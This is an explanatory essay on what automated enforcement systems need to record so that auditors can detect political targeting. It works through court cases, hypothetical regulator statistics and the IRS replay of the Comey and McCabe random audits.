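# What to record so that automated enforcement can be audited for political targeting

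## What political targeting is and what an auditor has to show

Political targeting in law enforcement means auditing, inspecting, investigating or prosecuting people, or cutting off their government money, because of their politics. It is a form of what lawyers call selective enforcement, in which officials apply a valid rule to some people because of who they are or what they believe, and leave alone others who did the same thing. The rule may be sensible and the person may well have broken it, but officials are wrong to choose someone for that reason.

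Accusations of political targeting long predate computers. *Democratic Accountability and Tax Enforcement* (Blank and Osofsky, 2024) traces a century of them against the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Franklin Roosevelt has been accused of using the agency against Senator Huey Long and the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst. Richard Nixon drew up a list of enemies he wanted investigated, and an article of impeachment in 1974 cited his attempts to use the agency for this. In 2013 an IRS official disclosed that her division had given extra scrutiny to applications for tax exemption from groups with words such as "Tea Party" or "Patriot" in their names.

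Software now helps government agencies choose whom to investigate. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, canvassed about 150 US federal departments and agencies. They found the IRS, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency among those building or using machine learning (programs that learn patterns from past cases) to direct investigators to high-risk people and firms. Language models, which read and write ordinary text, can sort letters, web pages and grant files in a similar way.

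An outsider who wants to know whether an automated enforcement system singles out critics needs its decision log, which records each case the system considers and what happened next. If the log is poor, the question may never be answered, because nobody can later record what information the system had at the time.

### Targeting and uneven effect

No enforcement agency can examine everyone, so each has to choose whom to examine. Blank and Osofsky distinguish "targeting" taxpayers from "focusing" on them, but concede that no technical test can separate the two, because the right focus depends partly on values. It is easier to maintain a narrower distinction between deliberate targeting, where politics is a reason for the choice, and uneven effect, where a rule chosen for other reasons falls harder on one political side.

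The best-measured example of uneven effect concerns race. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, whose work Blank and Osofsky describe, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though US tax returns do not ask for race. Most of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. Ranking people by the total dollars they had underreported would select Black taxpayers at a lower rate than others, whereas ranking them by the predicted chance of underreporting at least $100 selected them at a higher rate. A design choice that looks technical can therefore reverse a disparity without anyone intending it.

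A rule that flags late filers will catch small, new, volunteer-run groups, and in some years most of those may belong to the opposition. This is political targeting if an official picked the rule because it would catch the opposition. The same code has an uneven effect but isn't targeting if the agency picked it because late filing predicts fraud. An auditor therefore has to examine why officials adopted a rule as well as what it does. An intermediate case arises when an official notices that an innocent rule falls on critics and keeps it for that reason, which only a dated record of who saw what could reveal.

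### The steps of an automated enforcement system

Suppose a charity regulator has 40,000 charities on its register. These are the population, meaning everyone the rule applies to. Targeting can start here, before any software runs, if officials draw up an inspection programme that covers only the kinds of charity that critics tend to form.

Of the 40,000 charities, the regulator considers only the 6,000 that filed late or drew a complaint. These are its candidate pool, which means every charity the system considered for enforcement, whether or not action followed. Anyone who wants a critic investigated can file a complaint, or get a dozen friends to, and the critic will enter the pool through the normal process. Officials can also keep friendly charities out of the pool by exempting them before scoring begins, and a later study of the pool will not show that they are missing.

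A model then gives each of the 6,000 a risk score, which is used to rank cases for enforcement. Few designers would include an input labelled "criticised the minister", because an auditor would easily spot it. They are more likely to use inputs that correlate with politics, such as words in an organisation's name or the sources of its donations. A model trained on data from years when inspectors pursued critics will also score critics as higher risk. If the model is a language model, its written instructions can describe the sort of group to look for.

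Selection is the step that marks a case for enforcement action. Suppose the regulator selects the 300 cases with the highest scores. An official who can see the ranking might set the cutoff at 300 instead of 250 to include whoever is ranked 280th. If the system draws cases at random, someone could repeat the draw until a particular name comes up.

Human reviewers go through the 300, drop 60 and add 15 from further down the ranking. Each change is an override, meaning a departure from what the system recommended. Removing allies from the list shifts the burden onto critics, just as adding critics does, but attracts less notice.

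Inspectors now visit 255 charities. At this stage, the action, one charity may get a letter and another a frozen bank account for the same fault. Some critics may also get a visit that never went through the system. This is an off-log action, meaning an enforcement action with no entry in the decision log. The last stage is the outcome, which may be a fine, a closure or nothing. Outcomes feed into the next model, so the intensity of each inspection matters. Three weeks in one charity's files will turn up more faults than an afternoon in another's, and the model will treat that as a difference in conduct.

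Engstrom and Ho count audits and investigations as enforcement, whether or not a formal penalty follows, because, they argue, being singled out harms even someone the agency later clears. On that view, the log should begin no later than the audit or investigation, rather than at the first fine.

### What published totals leave out

Agencies tend to publish figures from the end of the sequence, such as the numbers of inspections and fines. Suppose the charity regulator reports its 255 inspections and a newspaper works out that 30 of them were of government critics. Readers would still need to know whether 30 is a lot.

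It depends on how many of the 6,000 candidates were critics, which the published total doesn't show. If 700 were, inspectors visited 4.3 per cent of the critics and 4.2 per cent of everyone else, and there is nothing to explain. If only 120 were, inspectors visited 25 per cent of the critics and 3.8 per cent of everyone else.

Even the second world does not prove targeting, because those 120 charities might have kept worse books. So the auditor looks for comparators, which are people or bodies in a similar position whom the agency treated differently. Here, a comparator would be a charity with no political profile that was just as late with its accounts and had much the same score, but that no inspector visited. Comparators are among the thousands of cases that the system considered but did not select. An agency has little operational reason to keep records of those cases, so designers have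 to make the system keep them.

The Tea Party affair shows how looking at the treatment of only one side can mislead. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2013 that the IRS had used "inappropriate criteria", and the outcry was about conservative groups. In 2017 the same office found that the IRS had also scrutinised applications from liberal organisations, as Blank and Osofsky recount. That finding weakens the claim of a one-sided campaign, but it doesn't show whether the two sides were scrutinised equally. To determine that, an auditor would need the rate of scrutiny for each side among similar applicants.

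### Fewer witnesses, more records

Much of what we know about past targeting comes from people who refused to take part or later talked about it. IRS officials refused to carry out audits Nixon wanted, and his White House counsel, John Dean, wrote that he and his associates were "unable to stimulate" them. John Kelly, a former chief of staff to Donald Trump, said in a sworn statement that Trump had discussed having the IRS and other agencies investigate two FBI officials.

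Automation leaves fewer such witnesses. Pursuing an enemy through a conventional audit department requires one person to open the file and another to sign it off, and either may object. Changing one input to a scoring model may take a single engineer, and the inspectors who receive the resulting list can act on it in good faith, with no wrongdoing of their own to confess. But software can also record every case it handles, including the ones it passes over, far more cheaply than clerks could. Whether automation makes targeting easier or harder to detect therefore depends heavily on whether someone built the log before the dispute began.

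### What courts ask for

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that uneven effect alone does not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection; the claimant must also show a discriminatory purpose. *Wayte v. United States* (1985) applied the same requirement to selective prosecution, so a claimant must show both effect and purpose.

*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) shows how hard it is to prove even the effect from outside. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States* (1995), one party's account written before the decision, describes the evidence. Federal prosecutors in California had charged five Black men with crack cocaine and firearms offences, and the men said prosecutors had chosen them because of their race. Their main evidence was an affidavit from a paralegal at the Federal Public Defender's office, who had reviewed the drug cases the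 office closed in 1991 and found that all 24 defendants charged with crack trafficking were Black.

In response, the trial judge ordered prosecutors to list three years of cases involving both crack and guns, give each defendant's race and explain their criteria for bringing crack charges in federal court. The government refused, the judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal by seven votes to four. The government objected that the 24 names included no one it had chosen not to prosecute. The defence had tried to fill that gap with second-hand remarks from a drug-treatment worker, a lawyer's statement that state courts tried many non-Black crack defendants, and a newspaper article. The government also identified 11 non-Black defendants indicted on crack charges in the same period.

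The Supreme Court refused to allow the discovery (the compulsory handing over of the government's records). It held that a claimant in a race case must show that similarly situated people of a different race were not prosecuted. Blank and Osofsky point out that defendants have no right to obtain the evidence they would need to succeed. The Justice Department's answer to this problem was that the government is not the only source of evidence about similar offenders, since anyone can look for them in the state courts. That argument has some force for public trials but very little for a risk ranking, because outsiders cannot find out which charities scored as high as the critic but were never contacted by an inspector.

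The law on retaliation for speech has slightly relaxed the requirement for comparators. The Supreme Court case *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) concerned Sylvia Gonzalez, a newly elected councillor in a small Texas town who had helped organise a petition to remove the city manager. The petition was found in her binder after a meeting, and she spent an evening in jail on a charge of removing a government record. She conceded that there was probable cause for her arrest, which normally defeats a retaliatory arrest claim. There is an exception for claimants with objective evidence that others in a similar position, who had not engaged in the same sort of speech, were not arrested.

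Gonzalez could not name any such person, so she offered a review of ten years of county charges under the same statute. It found 215 felony indictments, typically for making or using fake identity documents, and no charge against anyone for trying to steal a nonbinding or expressive document. The appeals court required her to identify people who had mishandled a petition and not been arrested. The Supreme Court held that "the demand for virtually identical and identifiable comparators goes too far". It reasoned that if nobody has ever been arrested for a kind of conduct, officers have probably let some instances go, especially where the law is old and the conduct is not new. It sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether her evidence was enough.

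Both Gonzalez and the Armstrong defendants were working from lists of people whom the authorities had charged. Her list was better because it covered everyone charged under one law in one county, so the absence of similar cases was evidence. But she still had to infer that others had done the same thing without being charged, because the list would look the same if nobody else in the county had ever taken a petition. A log of the whole candidate pool would let an auditor count those people instead.

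In some recent cases, claimants have relied on motive instead. Lawfare distinguishes selective prosecution, which depends on a comparison of similarly situated people, from vindictive prosecution, which depends on whether the charges would have been brought without a wish to retaliate. In 2026 a federal judge dismissed the criminal case against Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported and who had sued over it. Law & Crime's *Judge dismisses indictment and tosses case against Kilmar Abrego Garcia as 'retaliatory'* reports that the judge relied on a senior official's public statements tying the reopened investigation to the lawsuit, and on a timeline of nearly nine pages. This approach works when officials talk, but a discreet official with access to a scoring model would leave a court much less evidence unless the system kept dated records of who changed what.

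### The auditor's questions

An inspector general with a right to the files can examine them without first meeting the *Armstrong* threshold. The inspector general still faces much the same questions as a court, plus one from the ordinary rule on retaliation for speech, which Justice Alito set out in his concurrence in *Gonzalez*. Under that rule, once a claimant shows that protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor, the government must show that it would have acted the same way without that speech. For an automated system, an auditor can sometimes answer that question directly through replay, which means running the archived system again on the archived data to see whether it makes the same selections.

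| The auditor's question | What it bears on | The record that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom could the system have chosen? | Effect | An entry for every case in the candidate pool, with the route by which it got there |
| Did critics face action at a higher rate than others? | Effect | The same entries, plus critic labels (the auditor's own marking of cases that belong to critics or opponents of the government) |
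| Who in a similar position escaped? | Effect | The score and underlying data of each case, as they stood on the day |
| Why did this case score high? | Effect and purpose | The rules, model, inputs and any written instructions in force at the time |
| Would the system have picked this critic anyway? | Purpose | Code, data and seed (the starting number that fixes a random draw), complete enough for a replay |
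| Did a person step in, and for whom? | Purpose | Every override in either direction, with name, time and reason |
| Who asked for a rule or cut-off to change, and when? | Purpose | A dated history of changes and of requests from outside the agency |
| Did critics get harsher treatment after selection? | Effect | The action taken and its outcome, case by case |
| Is the log whole and unaltered? | Whether the other answers count | Tamper-evident storage, which exposes later changes, and a separate list of actions to check for off-log ones |

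## Recording every case considered, with its score and data at that moment

A hypothetical national regulator has 100,000 organisations on its register. Its software gives each one a risk score, so all 100,000 are in the candidate pool. An auditor has marked 2,000 of them as critics of the government. Over a year, inspectors visit 1,000 organisations, including 61 critics. They therefore visit 3.05 per cent of the critics and 0.96 per cent of the other organisations, so a critic is about three times as likely to be visited.

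An auditor who knows that much is already better off than the defendants in *Armstrong*, who had no count of the people prosecutors had not charged. But both a regulator that treats critics fairly and one that singles them out could produce these figures. To tell them apart, the auditor needs records of the 99,000 organisations that nobody visited.

### Two worlds with the same totals

Split the register by risk score into a high band of 5,000 organisations and a low band of 95,000. In both of the worlds below, inspectors visit 800 organisations from the high band and 200 from the low band. (Regulators often check some low scorers, at random or after a tip.)

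| | Critics | Critics inspected | Others | Others inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, high band | 360 | 58 (16.1%) | 4,640 | 742 (16.0%) |
| World A, low band | 1,640 | 3 (0.18%) | 93,360 | 197 (0.21%) |
| World B, high band | 100 | 16 (16.0%) | 4,900 | 784 (16.0%) |
| World B, low band | 1,900 | 45 (2.37%) | 93,100 | 155 (0.17%) |
| Total in either world | 2,000 | 61 (3.05%) | 98,000 | 939 (0.96%) |

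In World A, inspectors treated critics much like other organisations with similar scores. Critics got more visits because 18 per cent of them scored high, compared with 4.7 per cent of everyone else. There is no sign that anyone picked out critics after the scoring, but the score itself may be biased, so the auditor should also ask why critics scored high more often.

In World B, 5 per cent of both critics and other organisations scored high, so the scores explain none of the gap. It comes entirely from the low band, where critics were 14 times as likely as other organisations to get a visit. If inspectors had visited low-scoring critics at the same rate as low scorers in general, they would have visited 4 of them instead of 45. A significance test would almost rule out chance as the explanation.

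Suppose the regulator had kept scores only for the 1,000 organisations it inspected. In World A, the auditor would find that 58 of the 800 high-band visits, or 7.25 per cent, went to critics, who make up 2 per cent of the register. The auditor could mistake this for targeting, because showing that critics make up 7.2 per cent of the high band requires the scores of the 4,200 high-band organisations that got no visit. In World B, the auditor would find that 45 of the 200 low-band visits went to critics. The regulator could reply that critics are very common among low scorers, and the auditor would need the uninspected cases to prove that they make up only 2 per cent of that group.

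The same entries can reveal favouritism. Suppose friends of the minister run 30 organisations in the high band. At the usual rate of 16 per cent, about five should have had a visit. If none did, all 30 would be missing from a file of completed inspections, which lists only the organisations that inspectors visited.

### What to write down for each case

The system should open an entry as soon as it considers a case and add to it at each step. If it writes entries only at the end, cases that officials dropped early will be missing.

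| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | A permanent number that the agency also uses in its inspection and penalty files | An organisation that changes its name becomes two cases, and nobody can match visits to scores |
| Time | The date and time of every step, from the system's own clock | Nobody can tell whether a tip came before or after an official looked up the name |
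| Entry route | Routine scoring, a tip, an outside list or a search for a name, and who supplied it | A list of critics looks like ordinary casework |
| Score | The number the model gave on the day, with any later score as a separate entry | A new score overwrites the one officials acted on |
| Rank | The case's position and the number of cases in that ranking | A score of 0.62 might be 40th one week and 400th the next |
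| Cut-off | The threshold in force, and when and by whom it was set | An official can move the line after seeing the names |
| Input data | The values the model received, or a reference to a frozen copy of them | The auditor sees today's facts and takes them for the facts of that day |
| Stage and ground of dropping | Where the case stopped (before scoring, at the cut-off, in human review) and why | Exempted friends look the same as cases with low scores |

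Most cases stop at the cut-off, and software can record that reason automatically. Entries for organisations that somebody exempted before scoring matter more, because these organisations have no score or rank and a careless designer will leave them out. The reasons should come from a short fixed list, such as "exempt by statute", "duplicate", "could not identify" and "no inspector available", so that an auditor can count how often each one applied to critics and to others.

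The log should have no field for political views. The auditor later labels the cases that involve critics, in a separate file that uses the same case identifiers. If the agency kept its own list of critics, even to prove that it ignored them, a corrupt official could use the list to target them.

### Why a score worked out later is a poor substitute

An agency needs to store every score, even if it holds the data and the model that produced it, because both have usually changed by the time an auditor asks.

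Suppose an organisation filed its accounts late and scored 0.81 in March. Inspectors visited, the organisation caught up with its paperwork, and a clerk updated the register. An auditor who runs the model in September gets a score of 0.34 and sees a low-risk critic that inspectors visited for no apparent reason. The agency did nothing wrong, but it can't show that without the March score and the data behind it.

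Recomputed scores can also hide real targeting, because an inspection produces new data about whoever got inspected. In World B, suppose inspectors find some fault in four-fifths of the low-band organisations they visit, or 36 critics and 124 others. Recording those faults moves all 160 organisations into the high band the next time anyone runs the model. The regulator can now say that 52 of the 61 critics it inspected are high-risk, although only 16 of them scored high when officials chose them. On that measure, World B looks much like World A, where the figure is 58. An auditor with new scores for the whole register would still see that inspectors had visited 38 per cent of the high-band critics but 18 per cent of the other organisations in that band. But nothing would show that most of the visits to critics took place before those critics had a high score to justify them.

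Corrections to the data can mislead an auditor even when nobody has carried out an inspection. Suppose an organisation files its accounts on 28 February, the system scores it on 3 March, and a clerk enters the accounts on 10 March. The register now correctly shows that the accounts arrived in February, so an auditor would think that the system had penalised a punctual organisation for being late. The remedy is to store with each value both the date the fact became true and the date it was entered in the system. Database engineers call this a bitemporal record. It lets the auditor see what data the system held on 3 March, and it lets the agency correct a mistake without erasing the record of it.

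Models also change over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a US government body that studies how agencies work, lists drift among the well-documented problems with these systems. Drift means that a model becomes less accurate as conditions change from those in its training data. Agencies deal with it by retraining the model on newer cases, including their own inspections. If an agency has spent a year pursuing critics, retraining can therefore raise critics' scores and make the earlier targeting look justified.

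Keeping the old model solves only part of this problem. A score matters because it determines a case's rank, which also depends on the other organisations scored that day. To reconstruct the critic's rank, an auditor would need the old data for all 100,000 organisations as well as for the critic. It is far easier to record the score, rank and cut-off at the time.

### How a name gets into the pool

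Routine scoring applies the same rule to everyone. Every other way a case comes under consideration depends on somebody choosing it, so the log has to record who chose it and when.

Suppose the regulator in World B had recorded how each of its 200 low-band inspections began. A random draw accounts for 150 of them, including 3 critics, as expected in a band where 2 per cent are critics. The other 50 came from a list the minister's office sent, and 42 of those were critics. The auditor knew from the scores alone that something had happened in the low band. With the entry route recorded, the auditor also knows which list to ask for and whom to interview about it.

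A case can arrive by several routes, and the log should keep all of them in order. If an official looks up an organisation after a tip arrives, the official was probably following up the tip, but if the lookup came first, somebody may have arranged the tip. When a list comes in from outside, the agency should record who sent it and who accepted it, and keep the whole list as it arrived, because the names that officials ignored are also evidence.

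#### Student protesters and the list of 5,000

A 2025 American trial shows that it can be hard to reconstruct from memory how a case entered an enforcement process. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, the American Association of University Professors and other academic groups sued over the government's attempts to deport foreign students and scholars who had joined pro-Palestinian protests. The process relied on human analysts, and the judge mentioned no risk score when describing it, but a scoring system that accepted names from outside would raise the same problem.

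*Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025) is the trial judge's account. In early March 2025, senior officials at Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the immigration enforcement agency ICE, told its intelligence office to look at the protesters. The department's leadership also told Peter Hatch, who ran that office, to go through the more than 5,000 names on the website of Canary Mission, a group that publishes profiles of people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Hatch could not recall who had given him the instruction. Other names came from the website of a group called Betar US and from lists that Hatch's superiors gave him. Some of these leads apparently came from the office of Tom Homan, the president's "border czar".

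Hatch had to pull analysts from counterterrorism, cyber and other units to get through the names. The analysts normally wrote a report on everyone they reviewed, but this time there were so many names that they wrote reports only on people who had taken part in protests. Young found that fewer than 5 per cent of the roughly 5,000 people became the subject of a report, and put the total at about 100 to 200. The plaintiffs' lawyers put it at around 200 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark trial ends with court’s ruling to come*.

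That leaves more than 4,700 people whom the government looked into but wrote no report on. An analyst might have passed over one person because he was a US citizen, another because nobody could identify her, and a third because he had never been to a protest. With a one-line entry for each person, an auditor could tell these cases apart and check whether analysts had applied the grounds consistently. The office usually wrote a report on everyone it looked into, but it dropped that practice when the record would have been most useful.

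But even a perfect log of those 5,000 people would be of little use for comparing critics with others, because nearly all of them were on the list for their views. Analysts could apply one standard to every name and the government would still be investigating only one side. The comparison requires foreign students who had blocked a building or broken a similar rule for some other cause, and they were never on the list. An auditor therefore has to compare how people came to be considered, including how often the office took in lists from outside and what sort of people were on them. Hatch had held his post since 2019, and nobody had asked him to review protest activity before 2025.

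Hatch testified that his team had followed its standard methods and that the reports were purely factual, The Harvard Crimson reported. He said his office often acts on outside tips, though this list was ["unique" in its scale](S18). An agency is entitled to follow up a tip from a hostile source, which may well be accurate. Young nevertheless found that the officials had deliberately set out to chill protected speech, and in January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Establishing the facts took a nine-day trial with 15 witnesses, and Hatch still could not name the person who had sent him to the website. A log with a source field would have recorded that name from the first day.

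#### The mortgage referrals

A dispute at the US Federal Housing Finance Agency concerns searches for individual people. The agency supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which back a large share of American home loans and hold data on the borrowers. In 2025 its director, Bill Pulte, referred four public figures to the Justice Department for alleged mortgage fraud: New York Attorney General Letitia James, Senator Adam Schiff, Representative Eric Swalwell, and Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. The first three are Democrats, and a Democratic president appointed Cook.

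Pulte's critics say he started from the names. Raskin (2025), a Democratic congressman writing to Pulte, accused him of using the agency against people on the president's "political enemies list". In *Letter to GAO re FHFA Mortgage Fraud Investigations* (2025), published by the Office of Senator Cortez Masto, a group of Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to find out whether Pulte and his staff had misused their authority. Democracy Forward, a legal organisation opposed to the administration, sued the agency to obtain records, which it describes in *Weaponization of Federal Housing Finance Agency Investigations*. According to the group, the records show that the agency departed from its own inspector general's safeguards when someone opened the mortgage data of Schiff, Cook and James, and that Pulte personally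 reported Swalwell to the inspector general, citing an article in the Gateway Pundit, a far-right news site.

Pulte describes his campaign as a broad crackdown on mortgage fraud. According to a summary of the agency's annual report in *FHFA Seeks Direct Authority to Prosecute Mortgage Fraud* (The MortgagePoint, 2026), the agency receives tips about suspected fraud from the companies and banks it regulates and can pass them on to the authorities. When a newspaper reported on Fannie Mae investigators who had looked into the campaign before losing their jobs, an agency spokesperson accused the newspaper's anonymous sources of "completely fabricating false and defamatory claims" (Walter-Warner, *Fired Fannie Mae investigators probed Pulte’s fraud push*, 2025).

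Pulte also reportedly looked into one prominent Republican, Todd Blanche. Mother Jones' *Bill Pulte said he was cracking down on fraud* (2026), an article hostile to Pulte, cites a Wall Street Journal report that he did so after Blanche had criticised his pursuit of Democrats. If that is right, Blanche should be grouped with Pulte's critics, and an auditor who sorted people by party would wrongly count his case as evidence that Pulte was not partisan.

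The courts have not settled how the referrals began. Prosecutors charged James, but a judge threw out the case in November 2025 after finding that the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. A grand jury then refused to indict her again, according to Straight Arrow's *Trump’s top housing officials attempts to prosecute NY AG Letitia James again*, and her lawyer calls the allegations baseless. Cook and Schiff deny wrongdoing, and neither had been charged by June 2026. The GAO confirmed to CBS News that it was opening an investigation (*Congressional watchdog opens probe into Trump housing finance head Bill Pulte*). In October 2026, Mother Jones described it as still under way.

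Search records could settle much of this. If Fannie Mae sent in a tip about James one day and an official opened her file the next, the log would support the agency's general description of how it works. If someone searched for several of the president's opponents by name in one afternoon, with no tip on file, the log would support the critics. An official might instead have searched for a pattern, such as borrowers who had claimed two main homes at once. If that search had returned 3,000 people, they would be the candidate pool, and the agency would have to explain why it referred these four.

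The log could also show whether anyone opened the agency's files, which matters legally. The Office of Representative Min argues that Pulte would have broken the Privacy Act if he had taken agency records and disclosed them without authorisation. But counties keep mortgage documents in public registers, so somebody could have put together an accusation without using the agency's systems. A search log with no entries for James would help Pulte on the privacy question, but it wouldn't explain why he chose her.

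A search log is also of little use if the official whose searches it records can decide who reads it. Inman's *GAO Will Look Into Claims Pulte has Weaponized Fannie and Freddie* (2025) reports that, according to James's lawyers, Pulte fired the agency's acting inspector general, Joe Allen, after Allen sent prosecutors a complaint that Pulte had improperly obtained her records. Kingsley and Baynes's *FHFA watchdog accuses Pulte of ‘unprecedented’ obstruction* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the inspector general's office accused the agency of interfering with its oversight.

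#### What a search record needs

The log entry for each search should include the official's name, the time, the exact words of the query, the number of results and the files the official opened. It should also include the case or tip that prompted the search and the person who requested it. Some police systems for searching licence-plate records already require a reason. The system has to log searches that found nothing, because an official who looks up 50 critics is singling out critics even if only two of the searches find anything damaging.

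Downloads need their own entries because an official who copies the whole database to a laptop can search it there for any number of names, while the agency's system records only one event.

### How much to keep

The least burdensome way to cover uninspected cases is to keep a random sample of them. Suppose the regulator in World B keeps every inspected case and 5 per cent of the rest. The sample would contain about 93 of the 1,855 low-band critics that inspectors left alone. That would be enough to expose the targeting, because an auditor could estimate that inspectors had visited between 2 and 3 per cent of low-band critics, compared with 0.17 per cent of other low-band organisations.

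Sampling works badly in the high band, where only 84 critics went uninspected. A 5 per cent sample would contain about 4 of them, but could by chance contain 1 or 8. The auditor could then estimate that anywhere from 9 to 44 per cent of high-band critics were inspected, when the true figure is 16. A safer design keeps every high-band case and samples only the low band. In the example, that means keeping 1,000 inspected cases, 4,200 others from the high band and 4,740 from the low band, about a tenth of the register in total. Sampling critics at a higher rate would also help, but the agency would need a list of critics. The log must record each band's sampling rate so that the auditor can scale the numbers back up.

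Sampling has two drawbacks that no design can remove. A critic who complains about her inspection needs to compare her case with others that had similar scores, and if she is in the low band, 19 out of 20 of those cases will be missing from the record. A sample can also miss favours given to a few organisations. If officials quietly exempt 10 friendly organisations with low scores, there is a 60 per cent chance that a 5 per cent sample contains none of them.

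How much an agency saves by sampling depends on what it stores. The illustrative figures below assume that the regulator scores all 100,000 organisations every week and keeps the results for a year.

| What the regulator keeps | Assumed size | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|
| A short entry for every case, without the input data | 500 bytes per case | 2.6 gigabytes |
| An entry that includes every value the model received | 10 kilobytes per case | 52 gigabytes |
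| A fresh copy of every organisation's full file, with accounts and letters | 5 megabytes per case | 26 terabytes |
| One copy of every full file, then only the files that change | 2 per cent of files change each week | About 1 terabyte |

The short entries for the whole register would fit on a cheap memory stick, so a regulator of this size has no good financial reason to record only a sample of them. Storing the values the model received is affordable too. Only the full files need much storage, and at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, all 26 terabytes would cost about $520 a month. Sampling makes more sense for a system that scores a billion payments a day, where even the short entries would take up 500 gigabytes daily.

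The usual way to record bulky files is to keep a data snapshot, a read-only copy of the database as it stood when the model ran. Each log entry then refers to the snapshot instead of copying the data. This saves space and avoids spreading personal information through a log that many people may need to read. A privacy officer will reasonably worry about keeping extra data on thousands of people the agency never pursued, and a reference adds much less than a copy would.

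But a reference helps an auditor only if the snapshot still exists and contains the data the model used. If the agency deletes snapshots after one year and log entries after five, each entry's reference will point to deleted data for four years. A snapshot taken at midnight will not match the live data a model used at noon. It will also miss anything the model fetched from elsewhere, such as another agency's records or a web page that has since changed. A designer should therefore store the values the model received in the entry itself, for every case, and use the snapshot for the documents behind them. Staff can then pick a few old cases at random each month, score them again with the archived data and model, and compare the results with the logged scores. If they don't match, staff can fix the archive while the original data still exist.

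## Recording rules, code and random seeds so that a selection can be run again

In World A, the log showed that critics were more likely to score high, but not why. To find out why, an auditor needs the system that produced the scores. If the regulator has kept it, the auditor can try to run the selection again and check whether it picks the same organisations.

If a replay produces the same selections, that is good evidence that they came from the archived rules and that nobody added a name by hand afterwards. The auditor can then change one thing at a time and run the system again. Removing the input for foreign donations would show how many critics scored high because of it. Moving a cut-off from 300 back to 250 would show who was selected only because an official had extended the list.

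### What a replay needs

For each selection, the agency has to keep:

- the selection rules in plain words, with the date each version took effect, who wrote it and who approved it
- the exact version of the program that ran, and the versions of any other software it relied on
- the model file, which for a conventional scoring model holds the numbers it learned in training (for a language model, the written prompt matters just as much)
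- the cut-offs and input data from the decision log, with the input files in the order in which the program read them
- the seed for each random draw, the time someone fixed it, and the program that turned it into random numbers
- a record of every change after launch, however small, and of every run, including trial runs and runs that staff abandoned.

Designers easily overlook the order of records in the input files. If a program assigns random numbers in list order, sorting the list differently changes who gets which number, and the replay will fail even though all the data are correct.

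### How the IRS draws its random audits

A review of the IRS shows what rerunning a selection can achieve. Every year the agency picks thousands of individual tax returns at random for its National Research Program, which uses audits to measure how well different kinds of taxpayer comply with the law. According to Federal Times' *Tax audits of Comey, McCabe were random, inspector general says* (2022), the New York Times reported in July 2022 that James Comey, the former director of the FBI, had received one of these audits for his 2017 return. His former deputy, Andrew McCabe, had received one for 2019. Both men had become political foes of Donald Trump.

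The head of the IRS and members of Congress asked the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) to find out whether the tax returns had been drawn at random. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) explains how the selection works.

Before the tax season starts, IRS statisticians divide individual returns into 88 groups, called strata, by characteristics such as income and business earnings. They set each group's odds of selection by dividing the number of returns they want by the number they expect to receive. The lowest odds for 2019 were 1 in 65,005 (1,118 returns out of an expected 72,675,534), and the highest for 2017 were 1 in 138 (337 out of an expected 46,630). High earners face higher odds because there are fewer of them and the IRS is more interested in whether they comply.

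The statisticians also give a seed to the contractor who maintains the programs. The contractor enters it into a standard statistics package, which generates a file of 200 million numbers between 0 and 1. The numbers look random, but the same seed in the same program always gives the same numbers in the same order. The IRS uses this one file for the whole year.

Each week, the programs sort the newly processed returns by taxpayer number and give each return the next random number in the file. The IRS picks a return if its random number is no higher than its group's sampling rate. TIGTA gives the example of a return in the 1-in-138 group that comes tenth in the week's list and gets the tenth random number, 0.00085231. The group's rate is about 0.00723, so the return goes to audit.

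It would be very hard to target a particular taxpayer by choosing the seed for this draw. The statisticians hand over the seed before the filing season begins. A taxpayer's random number then depends on the week the IRS processes the return and on how many people with lower taxpayer numbers have their returns processed that week, which nobody can know in advance.

We can't tell from the odds alone whether someone picked the two men on purpose. If both were in the group with the highest odds of selection, the chance of drawing Comey for 2017 and McCabe for 2019 was about 1 in 28,000. But any two prominent opponents of the president would have raised the same suspicion. If 100 such opponents had filed in that group in both years, the chance of drawing at least one for each year would have been about one in five.

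### Running the draw again

In July 2022 the IRS asked a contractor that had not worked on the two draws to repeat them with the original programs and seeds. The contractor generated the 200 million numbers again and reran each week's selection, through April 2018 for the 2017 returns and July 2020 for the 2019 returns. IRS officials and the contractor compared the old and new selections return by return and found that they all matched, as did TIGTA in its own comparison.

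A hard-coded name would also have produced a match, because it would have come out both times. The investigators therefore ran several other checks.

| Check | Result | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor read the final selection program line by line | No details of any specific taxpayer | A name hidden in one of the other three programs |
| TIGTA searched the programs for the taxpayer numbers on 20 returns | None of them appeared | Anyone outside the 20 |
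| TIGTA looked at when the programs had changed | Three had not changed after launch, and the updates to the fourth did no harm to the selection | A bad rule that was there from the start |
| TIGTA checked whether 20 returns were in the right groups | They were | Other returns, moved to a group with higher odds |
| The contractor reran the 2017 program with a different seed | A different mix of taxpayers came up | A change that raised someone's odds without making selection certain |

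The last check makes up for the main weakness of an ordinary replay, because a hard-coded name would be selected again with any seed, while nearly all the other names would change.

The replay covered only the early months of each draw, because the IRS went on selecting 2017 returns until March 2019 and 2019 returns until May 2021. The agency had not kept the original file of random numbers, because its retention policies did not require it to, although the matching selections make it very likely that the new file was identical. It no longer had the original input files either, so the contractor had to start from the output of the first program, which extracts information from the tax records. If someone had removed a friend's return at that stage, it would have been missing from both the original draw and the replay. The code for 2019 also failed to recognise a new form for older taxpayers,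 so the IRS selected about 770 of those returns separately, and TIGTA did not test whether that selection was random.

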